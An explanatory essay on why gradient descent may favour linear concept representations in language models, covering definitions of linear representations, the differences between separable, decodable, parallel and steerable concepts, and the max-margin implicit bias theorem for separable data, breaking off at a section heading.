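# Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Toward Linear Concept Representations

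## What linear concept representations are, and what implicit bias means

A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers that its later stages operate on. A network has a linear representation of a concept if changing that concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes, shifts the vector in the same direction whatever else the text is about. Researchers have found such representations for gender, verb tense, language and many other concepts. They use them to read what a network encodes, and to change its output by adding a vector to its internal state. Nobody designs these representations into the network, and one proposed explanation for them is the implicit bias of gradient descent, the standard training method. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent may tend to arrive at those in which each concept has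 a consistent direction.

### From a context to the next token

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From a context x, say "Long live the", the model computes a vector f(x) with d entries, the embedding of the context. For each token y in its vocabulary the model also stores a vector g(y) of the same length, the unembedding of the token. The inner product f(x)·g(y), which is the sum of the products of matching entries, is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

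p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Only differences between logits matter here. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)), so a lead of 1 in the logit makes "queen" about 2.7 times as likely as "king". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, show that decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for language models, have this form. All the layers of the transformer sit inside f.

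Training fits the model to existing text. The cross-entropy loss for a context x is −log p(y | x), where y is the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the unembedding g(y) is (p(y | x) − 1)f(x). For any other token y′, the derivative with respect to g(y′) is p(y′ | x)f(x). A step therefore adds a multiple of f(x) to the unembedding of the correct token and subtracts multiples of f(x) from all the others.

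### Concepts as directions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation. "King" and "queen" are a counterfactual pair for the concept male⇒female, as are "man" and "woman", because the words in each pair differ only in that concept. The difference between the representations of the two words, such as g(queen) − g(king), is a concept vector. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word can be in French and Russian at once.

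A concept has a linear representation in the unembedding space if the concept vectors of all its counterfactual pairs point in the same direction, though their lengths may differ. Formally, they must all lie in the positive cone of a single vector v, the set of all αv with α > 0, which is a ray from the origin. Park and colleagues chose a ray over a full line because the sign matters. The vector from "king" to "queen" should point the same way as the vector from "man" to "woman", and the reverse vector should point the opposite way. They define linear representation in the embedding space similarly, using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second context in each pair must make the target concept more probable without changing the model's predictions about causally separable concepts.

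In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) apply the definition to an idealised language in which each token stands for one setting of m yes-or-no concepts. With three concepts there are eight tokens, and each concept has four counterfactual pairs, one for every setting of the other two. The concept is linear in the unembedding space if all four differences are positive multiples of one unit vector u, and linear in the embedding space if the same holds there for some unit vector v. If u and v are the same, Jiang and colleagues call the representation matched. Their definition is strict because it covers every combination of concepts, including those for which English has no single word.

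The first well-known observation of linear concept representations dates from 2013, when Mikolov and co-workers reported that in the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". Word analogies became the usual test. To complete "a is to b as c is to …", one subtracts the vector of a from that of b, adds that of c, and looks for the nearest word. How well this works depends on the questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on the analogy questions used at the time it was introduced, but below 30% on a larger benchmark called BATS.

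Park and colleagues looked for common directions in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta. They took 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS, and compared the concept vector of each word pair with the average over the other pairs for the same concept. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with that average much better than differences between random words did, but for thing⇒part they found no common direction. Even for the 26 concepts the alignment was approximate, so the cone definition describes an ideal. Researchers measure how close a model comes to it, most simply by the cosine similarity between the concept vectors of one concept (the parallelism score).

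The definition also doesn't cover every concept or every layer. It requires counterfactual pairs, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness corresponds to no particular pair of tokens. Some concepts have a different geometry. The survey by Lee and colleagues, for example, lists work in which the days of the week lie on a circle. Because f(x) is the last vector before the softmax, theory in this form covers only the final layer, whereas much of the empirical work on probing and steering concerns the middle layers.

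### What training leaves open

Predicting text perfectly does not by itself require a model to give related pairs a common direction, as a simple construction shows. Let the vectors have one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Let g(y) be 1 in the entry for y and 0 elsewhere, and let f(x) be the list of true log-probabilities of all tokens after x. The softmax then returns the true probabilities exactly, provided none of them is zero, so the loss is as low as it can be. Yet g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) are orthogonal, because no entry is nonzero in both. Real models can't use this particular solution because they have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

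At any dimension, the loss also stays the same if we replace every embedding f by Af and every unembedding g by A⁻ᵀg, where A is an invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is its inverse transpose. The two changes cancel in the inner product, so every logit and probability stays the same. But angles can change. Suppose two concept vectors of one concept are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Multiplying the second entry of every unembedding by 100 and dividing the second entry of every embedding by 100 changes the concept vectors to (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine similarity of −0.98, but doesn't change the model's predictions. Park and colleagues conclude that training with this loss does not determine an inner product on the representation space, and therefore does not determine angles.

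Exact parallelism is a special case, because two vectors that point in the same direction still do so after multiplication by an invertible matrix. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that "linear representation" covers a family of claims, which differ in which changes of coordinates count as merely redescribing the same representation. A claim about constant offsets remains true under any invertible linear map, while a claim about cosines remains true only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

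Park and colleagues measured alignment in LLaMA-2 with their own inner product, which weights directions by the inverse covariance of the unembeddings. An invertible map changes both the vectors and the covariance, and the two changes cancel, so the finding does not depend on the coordinates in which training ended. For the same reason, it cannot show that training favours coordinates in which concept vectors have a high ordinary cosine. Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They computed ordinary cosines in the same model and found some alignment within a concept and near-right angles between different concepts, though the alignment was weaker than in their simulations.

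A model is diverse if its embeddings span all d dimensions and the differences between its unembeddings do too. Marconato and colleagues show that if two models of the same dimension make the same predictions and one of them is diverse, then they differ only by an invertible map, and any given exact parallelism holds in both or in neither. In a diverse model, the vectors g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "woman" against "man" in every context. This condition is strict. For instance, a sentence about the strongest piece in chess makes "queen" much more likely than "king" but doesn't have a corresponding effect on "woman" and "man", so we should expect only approximate parallelism in models of real text.

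Without diversity, equal predictions determine even less about the vectors. If all embeddings have a zero in some direction, the unembeddings can have any component along it without changing the predictions, so concept vectors that match in every other component can still point in very different directions. Marconato and colleagues observe that this does not seem to happen in real models. Plots of the few directions of largest variation in a model's vectors show parallel differences, which would not appear if large arbitrary components dominated the variation. Something besides equal predictions must therefore be narrowing down the models that training produces. Marconato and colleagues suggest either that modellers happen to choose dimensions at which diversity holds, or that the training algorithm or the architecture has a bias of its own. They do not decide between these explanations.

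### Implicit bias

An implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though the loss has no term favoring those solutions. As *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) recounts, much of the interest in implicit bias comes from the question of why networks with many more parameters than training examples still do well on new data. Implicit bias is a leading candidate explanation.

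In the standard example, a linear model predicts w·x from two weights w = (w₁, w₂), and the training data consist of a single example with input (1, 2) and target 1. The squared error is zero at every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, including (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4). Gradient descent starts from (0, 0) with step size 0.05. The gradient of (w·x − 1)² is 2(w·x − 1)x, which is always a multiple of the input (1, 2). The first step leads to (0.1, 0.2), the second to (0.15, 0.3), and the sequence converges to (0.2, 0.4). This is the point on the line with the smallest norm, or distance from the origin, even though the loss does not include the norm.

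*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general argument for any such problem with fewer examples than weights. Each gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent can only change the weights by adding such combinations. Exactly one perfect fit differs from the starting weights by such a combination, and it is the perfect fit nearest to the start. If gradient descent converges to a perfect fit, it converges to this one, whatever the step size and whether each step uses all the examples or a random few.

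The starting point does matter. From (1, 1), gradient descent on the same example ends at (0.6, 0.2). The algorithm also matters. Mirror descent with an entropy potential is related to gradient descent but takes its steps in the logarithms of the weights. From the same start, it ends at (0.5, 0.25), by a theorem in the same paper. The data, model and loss are identical in the two runs, so the optimizer alone causes the difference. The two solutions also make different predictions on inputs outside the training set. For (1, 0), the first predicts 0.6 and the second predicts 0.5.

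Each training step changes an unembedding by multiples of context embeddings, just as each step in the example changes the weights by multiples of the input. If the embeddings are fixed and the unembeddings start at zero, the unembeddings can never acquire a component in a direction orthogonal to every embedding. Training therefore never introduces the arbitrary components that the unembeddings could have without changing the predictions. In a real model, the embeddings change throughout training and the weights start at random values, so the argument does not apply directly, but it shows how an optimizer could exclude components that the loss permits.

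### Four possible sources of linearity

Shared directions in a trained model can come from the loss, the data, the architecture or the optimizer. The loss matters because, with softmax and cross-entropy, log-odds are linear in the embedding, so a regularity in the log-odds becomes a regularity in the vectors. The data supply such regularities to the extent that human text contains them. If the odds of "queen" over "king" rise in nearly the same contexts and proportions as the odds of "woman" over "man", a diverse model that has learned the text well must reflect this, whichever algorithm trained it. The architecture adds constraints, above all the dimension d, since a model with few dimensions cannot give every pair of tokens its own direction. The optimizer selects among the solutions that the other three leave equally good.

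It is easiest to tell what the optimizer contributes when a result holds for every solution that minimises the loss, because the optimizer then contributes nothing. Marconato and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, and they explicitly set aside optimisation difficulties such as local minima. The optimizer's effect is also clear when only the algorithm changes, as in the two runs from (1, 1), because any change in the outcome is then due to the optimizer. Most claims about linear representations fall between these two cases. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, give one derivation from matching log-odds, which is a condition on what the model has learned from its data, and another from gradient descent on a simplified part of the training problem. They hold that the resulting structure is not specific to any architecture. Even when a proof assumes gradient descent, its conclusion may follow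 from the loss or the data, so each result needs to be checked for whether the loss, the data, the architecture or the optimizer is responsible.

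## Separable, decodable, parallel and steerable: four different claims

Researchers call a concept "linear" based on any of at least four different findings. A concept is separable in a set of data if a hyperplane, a flat boundary, separates every internal vector with the concept from every one without it. It is decodable if a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the internal vectors, also labels new data correctly. It is parallel if its concept vectors point in the same direction in every context. It is steerable if adding some direction to the internal vector changes the model's output as intended.

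Park and colleagues already drew a similar distinction by asking separately, as Lee and colleagues recount, whether the counterfactual pairs of a concept share a subspace, whether a probe can measure the concept, and whether a steering vector can change it. None of the four properties guarantees another without extra conditions, so explaining why training produces one may not explain the others. Many later papers nevertheless cite the linear representation hypothesis as a general justification for probes and steering vectors.

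### Four points in three dimensions

Suppose items differ in shape s (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and colour c (+1 for red, −1 for blue), and a network represents each item by the vector (s, c, k·s·c). Here k sets how strongly the vector depends on the combination of shape and colour.

For k = 1, the four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a plane can split them according to any of the 16 possible labellings. The first coordinate separates squares from circles, the second separates red from blue, and the third separates items with s = c from items with s ≠ c. But the vector from circle to square is (2, 0, 2) for red items and (2, 0, −2) for blue ones. Their inner product is 4 − 4 = 0, so they are perpendicular and the parallelism score α is 0.

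For k = 0.5 the shape vectors are (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), so α = (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, and all 16 labellings remain separable. For k = 0 the points form a flat square, and both shape vectors are (2, 0, 0), so α = 1. This is the only arrangement with perfectly parallel shape vectors, and also the only one in which some labelling is not separable. "Same or different" is not separable here because no plane separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

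Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive the general relation. Any representation r(s, c) of two binary concepts has exactly one expansion of the form

r(s, c) = r₀ + s·r_S + c·r_C + s·c·r_SC.

The vector r_S is the contribution of shape whatever the colour, and r_SC is the interaction, the part that depends on both jointly. In the example, r_S = (1, 0, 0) and r_SC = (0, 0, k). Subtracting the circle from the square of the same colour gives a shape vector of 2(r_S + r_SC) for red items and 2(r_S − r_SC) for blue ones. If r_S and r_SC are orthogonal, both shape vectors have the squared length 4(‖r_S‖² + ‖r_SC‖²), and their inner product is 4(‖r_S‖² − ‖r_SC‖²). Dividing the inner product by the squared length gives

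α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖r_SC‖²/‖r_S‖².

This ν is the interaction ratio, and in the example it equals k², so α is negative when k > 1. For k = 2, α is −0.6, which means the circle-to-square direction among red items points partly along the square-to-circle direction among blue items.

Yang and colleagues assume that exchanging all squares with circles, or all red items with blue ones, leaves the inner products between items unchanged. Orthogonality follows from this symmetry, and without it the formula can fail. If r_S = (1, 0) and r_SC = (0.5, 0), the shape vectors are (3, 0) and (1, 0). They point the same way, so α = 1, although the formula gives 0.6 for ν = 0.25. The two vectors differ only in length, which the cone definition of Park and colleagues permits. Yang and colleagues show that α = 1 is equivalent to that definition. The squared distance between the two shape vectors,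 after scaling each to length 1, is 2(1 − α), which is zero only at α = 1. α therefore measures how close the vectors are to meeting the definition, and it can rise and fall during training.

### Why separability is weak evidence

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can produce. Suppose N points lie in d dimensions in general position, which means no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. The number of separable labellings is

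C(N, d) = 2·[B(N−1, 0) + B(N−1, 1) + … + B(N−1, d)],

where B(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The proof adds points one at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way, and it extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point costs one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and the sum follows.

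For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The two that are not separable are "same or different" and its reverse. For four points in three dimensions, it gives all 16. With N points in d dimensions, every labelling is separable when N is at most d + 1, and exactly half are separable when N = 2(d + 1). When d is large, almost every labelling is separable if N is somewhat below 2(d + 1), and almost none are if N is somewhat above it.

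In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a hyperplane can reproduce any labelling of 4,097 points in general position, even a random one. Studies of language models often use samples this small. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), for example, estimated concept directions in hidden states of several thousand dimensions from fewer examples than dimensions. We would learn nothing about the concept from finding that such a sample is separable.

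Separability also doesn't depend on angles. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) count the fewest points of the other class that a half-space can contain if it contains the whole target class. They prove that this count doesn't change under an injective affine map, which applies a linear map and then a shift, and keeps distinct points distinct. Any change in separability between layers must therefore come from a nonlinearity or from a map that discards information. In the four-point example, multiplying the third coordinate by 4 raises k from 0.5 to 2. All labellings stay separable, but α falls from 0.6 to −0.6.

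Parallel concept vectors don't guarantee separability either. For example, the four items could lie on a line, with the red circle at 0, the red square at 1, the blue circle at 2 and the blue square at 3. Both shape vectors equal 1, so α = 1, yet no single threshold separates the circles at 0 and 2 from the squares at 1 and 3. This happens because changing the colour moves the vector along the shape direction. If changing the colour moves it only at right angles to the shape direction, and the items of each kind lie close together, parallelism does imply separability.

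### What a probe's accuracy shows

Decodability, unlike separability, requires a probe to work on data it was not fitted to. A probe can fit thousands of coin-flip labels and still be right only half the time on new ones. A concept can also be decodable without being separable. If the two classes overlap a little, a probe may be right 95% of the time even though no hyperplane separates them perfectly.

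A probe can do well on unseen sentences by memorising a label for each word, because these sentences mostly consist of words it met in training. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed this in 2019 with control tasks. They assigned a random label to each word in the vocabulary, the same label at every occurrence, and trained probes to predict it from a model's vectors. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by learning which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang proposed reporting selectivity, the accuracy on the real task, such as naming a word's part of speech, minus the accuracy on the control task. Popular probes on ELMo, an early model that computes a vector for each word in its context, were not very selective. Their high accuracy on parts of speech may reflect only that the vectors identify words well enough for the probes to memorise the answers.

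Low probe accuracy can also be misleading. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and co-workers on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black from white discs with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" against "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, reached 99%. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or yours and white is to move. "Black or white" is therefore a "same or different" label over concepts that the network represented linearly. Such a label is not separable when the four points form a flat square.

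An accurate probe doesn't establish parallelism if its training data cover all contexts, even if it hasn't memorised anything. In the four-point example, the average square minus the average circle is (2, 0, 0) for every k. A probe along this direction labels shape equally well at k = 0, where α = 1, and at k = 1, where α = 0. Training a probe in one context and testing it in another is more informative. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) used such a test on a deliberately nonlinear representation, made by training a network to encode five variables in as many dimensions as possible while keeping enough information to reconstruct them. Only about 4% of the network's units were active for any one input, and the representation had nearly 200 effective dimensions. Linear classifiers trained on one half of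 the range of the variables worked well in that half, but their performance fell sharply in the other.

### How well a probe transfers to another context

Yang and colleagues derive a formula for the error in such a test. Let u_red and u_blue be the shape vectors for the two colours, computed between class means. The probe is the unit vector along u_red. Measured from their midpoint, the two blue class means lie at +u_blue/2 and −u_blue/2. Projected onto the probe, they lie at +‖u_blue‖α/2 and −‖u_blue‖α/2, because α is the cosine of the angle between the two shape vectors. If the scores of individual blue items scatter around these values in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the error rate is approximately

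Φ(−‖u_blue‖·α/(2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At α = 0 the error is 50%, and for negative α the probe does worse than chance.

Applied to the four-point example with normally distributed noise of σ = 0.5 in every direction, the formula gives these error rates:

| k | α | Red probe on red items | Red probe on blue items | Probe trained on both colours |
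|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 | −0.6 | under 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% |

A stronger interaction moves red squares and red circles further apart, which makes the red probe better on red items, but it also makes that probe worse on blue items. The probe trained on both colours is unaffected, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

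The formula centres the blue items on the midpoint of their own class means, so it applies only to a probe with the right threshold for them. For the items at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a probe that kept its red threshold of 0.5 would classify both blue items as squares, even though α = 1. Parallel shape vectors are also not sufficient if the noise is large. With k = 0 and σ = 5, they are perfectly parallel, but the probe is wrong 42% of the time.

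In simulations by Yang and colleagues, probe error on a deep network trained on synthetic data closely followed the formula. They also tried to change α in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, by switching off the nonlinearity in the block just before the vectors they measured. This raised α for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as English⇒Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. Probe accuracy on new data improved or stayed the same for 17 of the concepts. The average gain was only about one percentage point, so the result supports the predicted direction of the effect more than its practical importance.

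### Why steering needs its own evidence

Steering depends on what the rest of the network computes from the altered vector, whereas the other three properties depend on the vectors alone. Suppose one entry of the final embedding records perfectly whether a text is formal, but every unembedding has a zero in that entry. Formality is then separable, decodable and parallel, yet adding to the entry changes no logit. Suppose also that another entry of the embedding is zero for every real text, but the corresponding entry is much larger in the unembedding of "good" than in that of "bad". Adding to this entry of the embedding makes "good" more likely relative to "bad", although no probe could learn anything from it.

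At the final layer, adding a vector v to the embedding changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by v·(g(queen) − g(king)). If the concept vectors for gender in the unembeddings are parallel, meaning that all are positive multiples of one vector, the change has the same sign for every gender pair. Adding v may still change the odds of unrelated words.

At earlier layers, the result of steering depends on which parts of the vector later layers use. In the four-point example, if k = 0, adding the average shape vector (2, 0, 0) to a red circle produces exactly a red square. If k = 1, it produces (1, 1, −1), which is equally far from the red square, the blue square and the original red circle. Steering still succeeds if later layers use only the first coordinate. Parallel concept vectors make it more plausible that one direction will work in every context, but they are neither necessary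 nor sufficient for this.

A concept may also be decoded best along one direction and steered best along another. Suppose a hidden state is (y + n, n), where y is +1 or −1 according to the concept and n is noise. The probe (1, −1) recovers y exactly because the noise cancels. But changing the concept moves the state only along (1, 0), and adding (1, −1) would change the second entry as well. A change of coordinates also affects steering directions and probes differently, as it does embeddings and unembeddings, which is why Park and colleagues needed their own inner product to relate probing to steering.

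Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the two directions coincide in the ordinary geometry of hidden states. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, three open models from different companies. For each model and concept, they computed a range of directions, starting with the difference between the two class means, Δμ, and taking increasing account of the scatter within each class, as the probe (1, −1) does in the example. They used each direction as a probe on held-out texts and as a steering vector. To compare the steering effects fairly, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

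The best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the six combinations of model and concept. Adjusted directions gave the best probes, with an AUROC (the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it) of 0.96–0.98. The mean difference scored 0.60–0.89, but the best steering directions were close to it. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. That gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the probing and steering texts matched, so much of it probably came from the choice of texts. The gap between the best directions for probing and steering was more robust. It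 persisted with matched texts and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

The earlier comparisons that Sadeghi and Becker cite mostly agree. In a 2025 comparison by Wu and co-workers, a trained probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well but had different effects when used as interventions.

Directions for reading a concept also carried over between models better than directions for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of the three models on neutral text and used them to transfer both kinds of direction. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe, while the transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The share kept was lower for steering in 11 of 12 cases. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds fixed in advance, and the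 maps may have caused part of the loss.

Some concepts that a probe can decode don't respond to steering at all. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of agents that call software tools, in which a probe reached an AUC of 99% while the model still failed to act. It also cites work by Nadaf in which steering works even though a probe can't decode the concept.

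Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a measurement that predicts which concepts will respond to steering. He applied the model's unembeddings to the hidden states of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens, and checked how often the correct next token ranked first. Across 24 binary concepts in five models, the highest accuracy at any layer correlated strongly with the largest steering effect (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). Billa also tried five broader tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For all five, a small nonlinear network could recover the answer to more than 70% of prompts at layer 15, but the logit lens recovered none at that layer and steering had no effect.

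The recovering network was nonlinear, so this result doesn't show that a linear probe would have succeeded where steering failed. The correlation is also less surprising than it looks, because Billa measured steering by the probability of the answer token, which depends on the same unembeddings as the logit lens. The correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant across the broader tasks, which differed in format and number of possible answers. The strong correlations appeared in concept families that Billa built to remove those differences. They support the narrower conclusion that steering works where the added direction already aligns with the model's output.

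## Why gradient descent on separable data finds the max-margin direction

If one hyperplane separates two classes, infinitely many usually do, because a slight tilt leaves every point on its correct side. The cross-entropy loss alone doesn't determine which of them training finds, because scaling up the weights of any of them brings the loss as close to zero as we like. Gradient descent nevertheless tends to the hyperplane whose distance to the nearest data point is largest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, and later proofs about concept directions build on their theorem. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* connects this result to performance on new data, since standard bounds on test error are tighter for classifiers with a large margin.

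### The theorem for linear classifiers

A linear classifier with weights w predicts the label +1 if w·x is positive and −1 if negative. Multiplying every input by its label turns each negative example into an equivalent positive one, so we can treat all labels as +1. The training loss is then Σ ℓ(w·xₙ), and the classifier is correct on a point when its score w·xₙ is positive. For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss ℓ(u) = log(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

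Soudry and colleagues assume that some vector w\* gives every training point a positive score. They also assume that the loss is smooth, decreases toward zero without reaching it, and has an exponential tail, which means that for large u its slope shrinks like e⁻ᵘ. The logistic loss satisfies these conditions. Finally, the step size must be below a threshold set by the curvature of the loss and the size of the data. Training can start from any weights. After t steps,

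w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every training point. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The weights therefore grow without bound while their direction tends to that of ŵ.

This is the max-margin direction. The distance of a point from the boundary is w·xₙ/‖w‖. If the nearest point has a score of 1, its distance is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the largest margin. The boundary here passes through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every input adds an intercept b, but gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b². The usual support vector machine minimises only ‖w‖², so the two boundaries can differ.

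The starting point affects which solution gradient descent reaches under squared error, but it doesn't affect the limiting direction under a loss with an exponential tail, because any finite initial vector becomes negligible as the weights grow.

### Why only the closest points matter in the end

The weights cannot converge to a finite value. The gradient of the loss is Σ ℓ′(w·xₙ)xₙ. Its inner product with w\* is negative for every w, because each slope ℓ′(w·xₙ) is negative and each score w\*·xₙ is positive, so the gradient is never zero. But gradient descent on a smooth loss, with a small enough step, drives the gradient toward zero. This requires every slope ℓ′(w·xₙ) to go to zero, so every score w·xₙ must go to infinity, and so must the norm of w.

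Suppose for simplicity that the loss is exactly e⁻ᵘ and that w grows along a fixed direction v, so w ≈ g·v with g increasing. A step of gradient descent then adds a multiple of

Σ exp(−g·(v·xₙ))·xₙ.

Each gradient step adds a multiple of every point to w, and a point's coefficient shrinks exponentially as its score grows. For two points with v·x = 1 and v·x = 2, the nearer point's coefficient is about 150 times the other's at g = 5 and about 22,000 times at g = 10. Eventually almost all movement comes from the support vectors, the points closest to the boundary, and the direction of w tends to that of a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients.

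If we rescale this limit so that the closest points have a score of 1, we get

ŵ = Σ αₙxₙ, with αₙ ≥ 0, and αₙ = 0 unless ŵ·xₙ = 1.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the margin problem, which any solution must satisfy. For a linear classifier, any vector that satisfies them is also a solution. Let u be any other vector that gives every point a score of at least 1. Then u·ŵ = Σ αₙ(u·xₙ) ≥ Σ αₙ, while ‖ŵ‖² = Σ αₙ(ŵ·xₙ) = Σ αₙ. So u·ŵ ≥ ‖ŵ‖², which means u cannot be shorter than ŵ.

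The weights grow logarithmically because the gradient shrinks exponentially with the score. If w = ŵ·log t, a support vector has a score of log t, so its coefficient in the gradient is e^(−log t) = 1/t, which is the rate at which log t grows. In their full proof, Soudry and colleagues also show that the direction converges, and they bound the errors from the other points and from losses that are only approximately exponential.

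For example, take three positive points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3), the exponential loss, and gradient flow from (0, 0). Swapping the two coordinates leaves the data unchanged, so the weights have the form (a, a), and a grows at the rate

e⁻ᵃ + 3e⁻⁶ᵃ.

The second term soon becomes negligible, which leaves a ≈ log t. The first two points' contributions to the gradient then shrink as about 1/t, while the third point's contribution shrinks as t⁻⁶. At t = 100, the exponential weights are about 0.01 for each of the first two points and 10⁻¹² for the third. The direction is (1, 1), the sum of the two support vectors.

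Symmetry alone would give (1, 1) here, so we move the third point to (3, 1). The average of the three points now lies along (2, 1), but the max-margin direction is still (1, 1), because it gives the third point a score of 4, well above the other two points' score of 1. The max-margin direction depends only on the hardest examples, unlike a difference between class means, which depends on all of them.

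### How much is due to the loss and how much to the algorithm

Distant points become irrelevant because the loss has an exponential tail. If its slope shrank like u⁻² instead, a point with twice the score of another would always have a quarter of its influence on the gradient, however large the weights became. Follow-up work that Soudry and colleagues cite confirms that losses with polynomial tails don't lead to the max-margin direction.

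The direction also depends on the algorithm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a margin based on the sum of the absolute weights if its steps are small enough. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the Adam optimizer reached zero training errors but not the max-margin direction. Rosset and co-workers showed in 2004 that adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss and letting λ go to zero leads to the max-margin direction. On separable data, gradient descent reaches the same direction without an explicit penalty.

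The theorem also covers more than two classes. With softmax and cross-entropy, each class k has a weight vector wₖ. Gradient descent converges in direction to the set of weight vectors with the smallest total squared norm that scores the correct class at least 1 higher than every other class on every training example. A language model with fixed embeddings has the same form, with tokens as the classes and unembeddings as their weight vectors. But the theorem requires a single correct token for each context, and real text often continues the same context in several ways.

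### Why the direction converges slowly

The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t. The main term ŵ·log t grows slowly and the remainder ρ(t) usually tends to a nonzero limit, so the remainder's share of the total shrinks slowly. Soudry and colleagues give a simple construction in which these rates are exact.

Two positive points, (1, 0) and (0, ½), are enough to see the gap. The vector ŵ is (1, 2), and gradient flow from zero with the exponential loss has the exact solution w(t) = (log(1 + t), 2·log(1 + t/4)). This gives:

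| Time t | Training loss | Angle from the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 8.7° |
| 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9° |
| 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5° |
| 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2° |

Squaring the training time roughly halves the angle between the weight vector and the max-margin direction. A run that stops once the loss looks negligible may therefore leave the weight vector pointing noticeably away from that direction. Continued training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors.

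Soudry and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003. The error on validation images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory explains why this can happen with linear classifiers. If the max-margin boundary puts a validation point on the wrong side, the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label as the weights grow, and the loss on that point grows like log t. The convolutional network is not linear, so the experiment shows only that its behaviour resembles what the theory predicts for linear classifiers.

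### Networks whose output scales with a power of the weights

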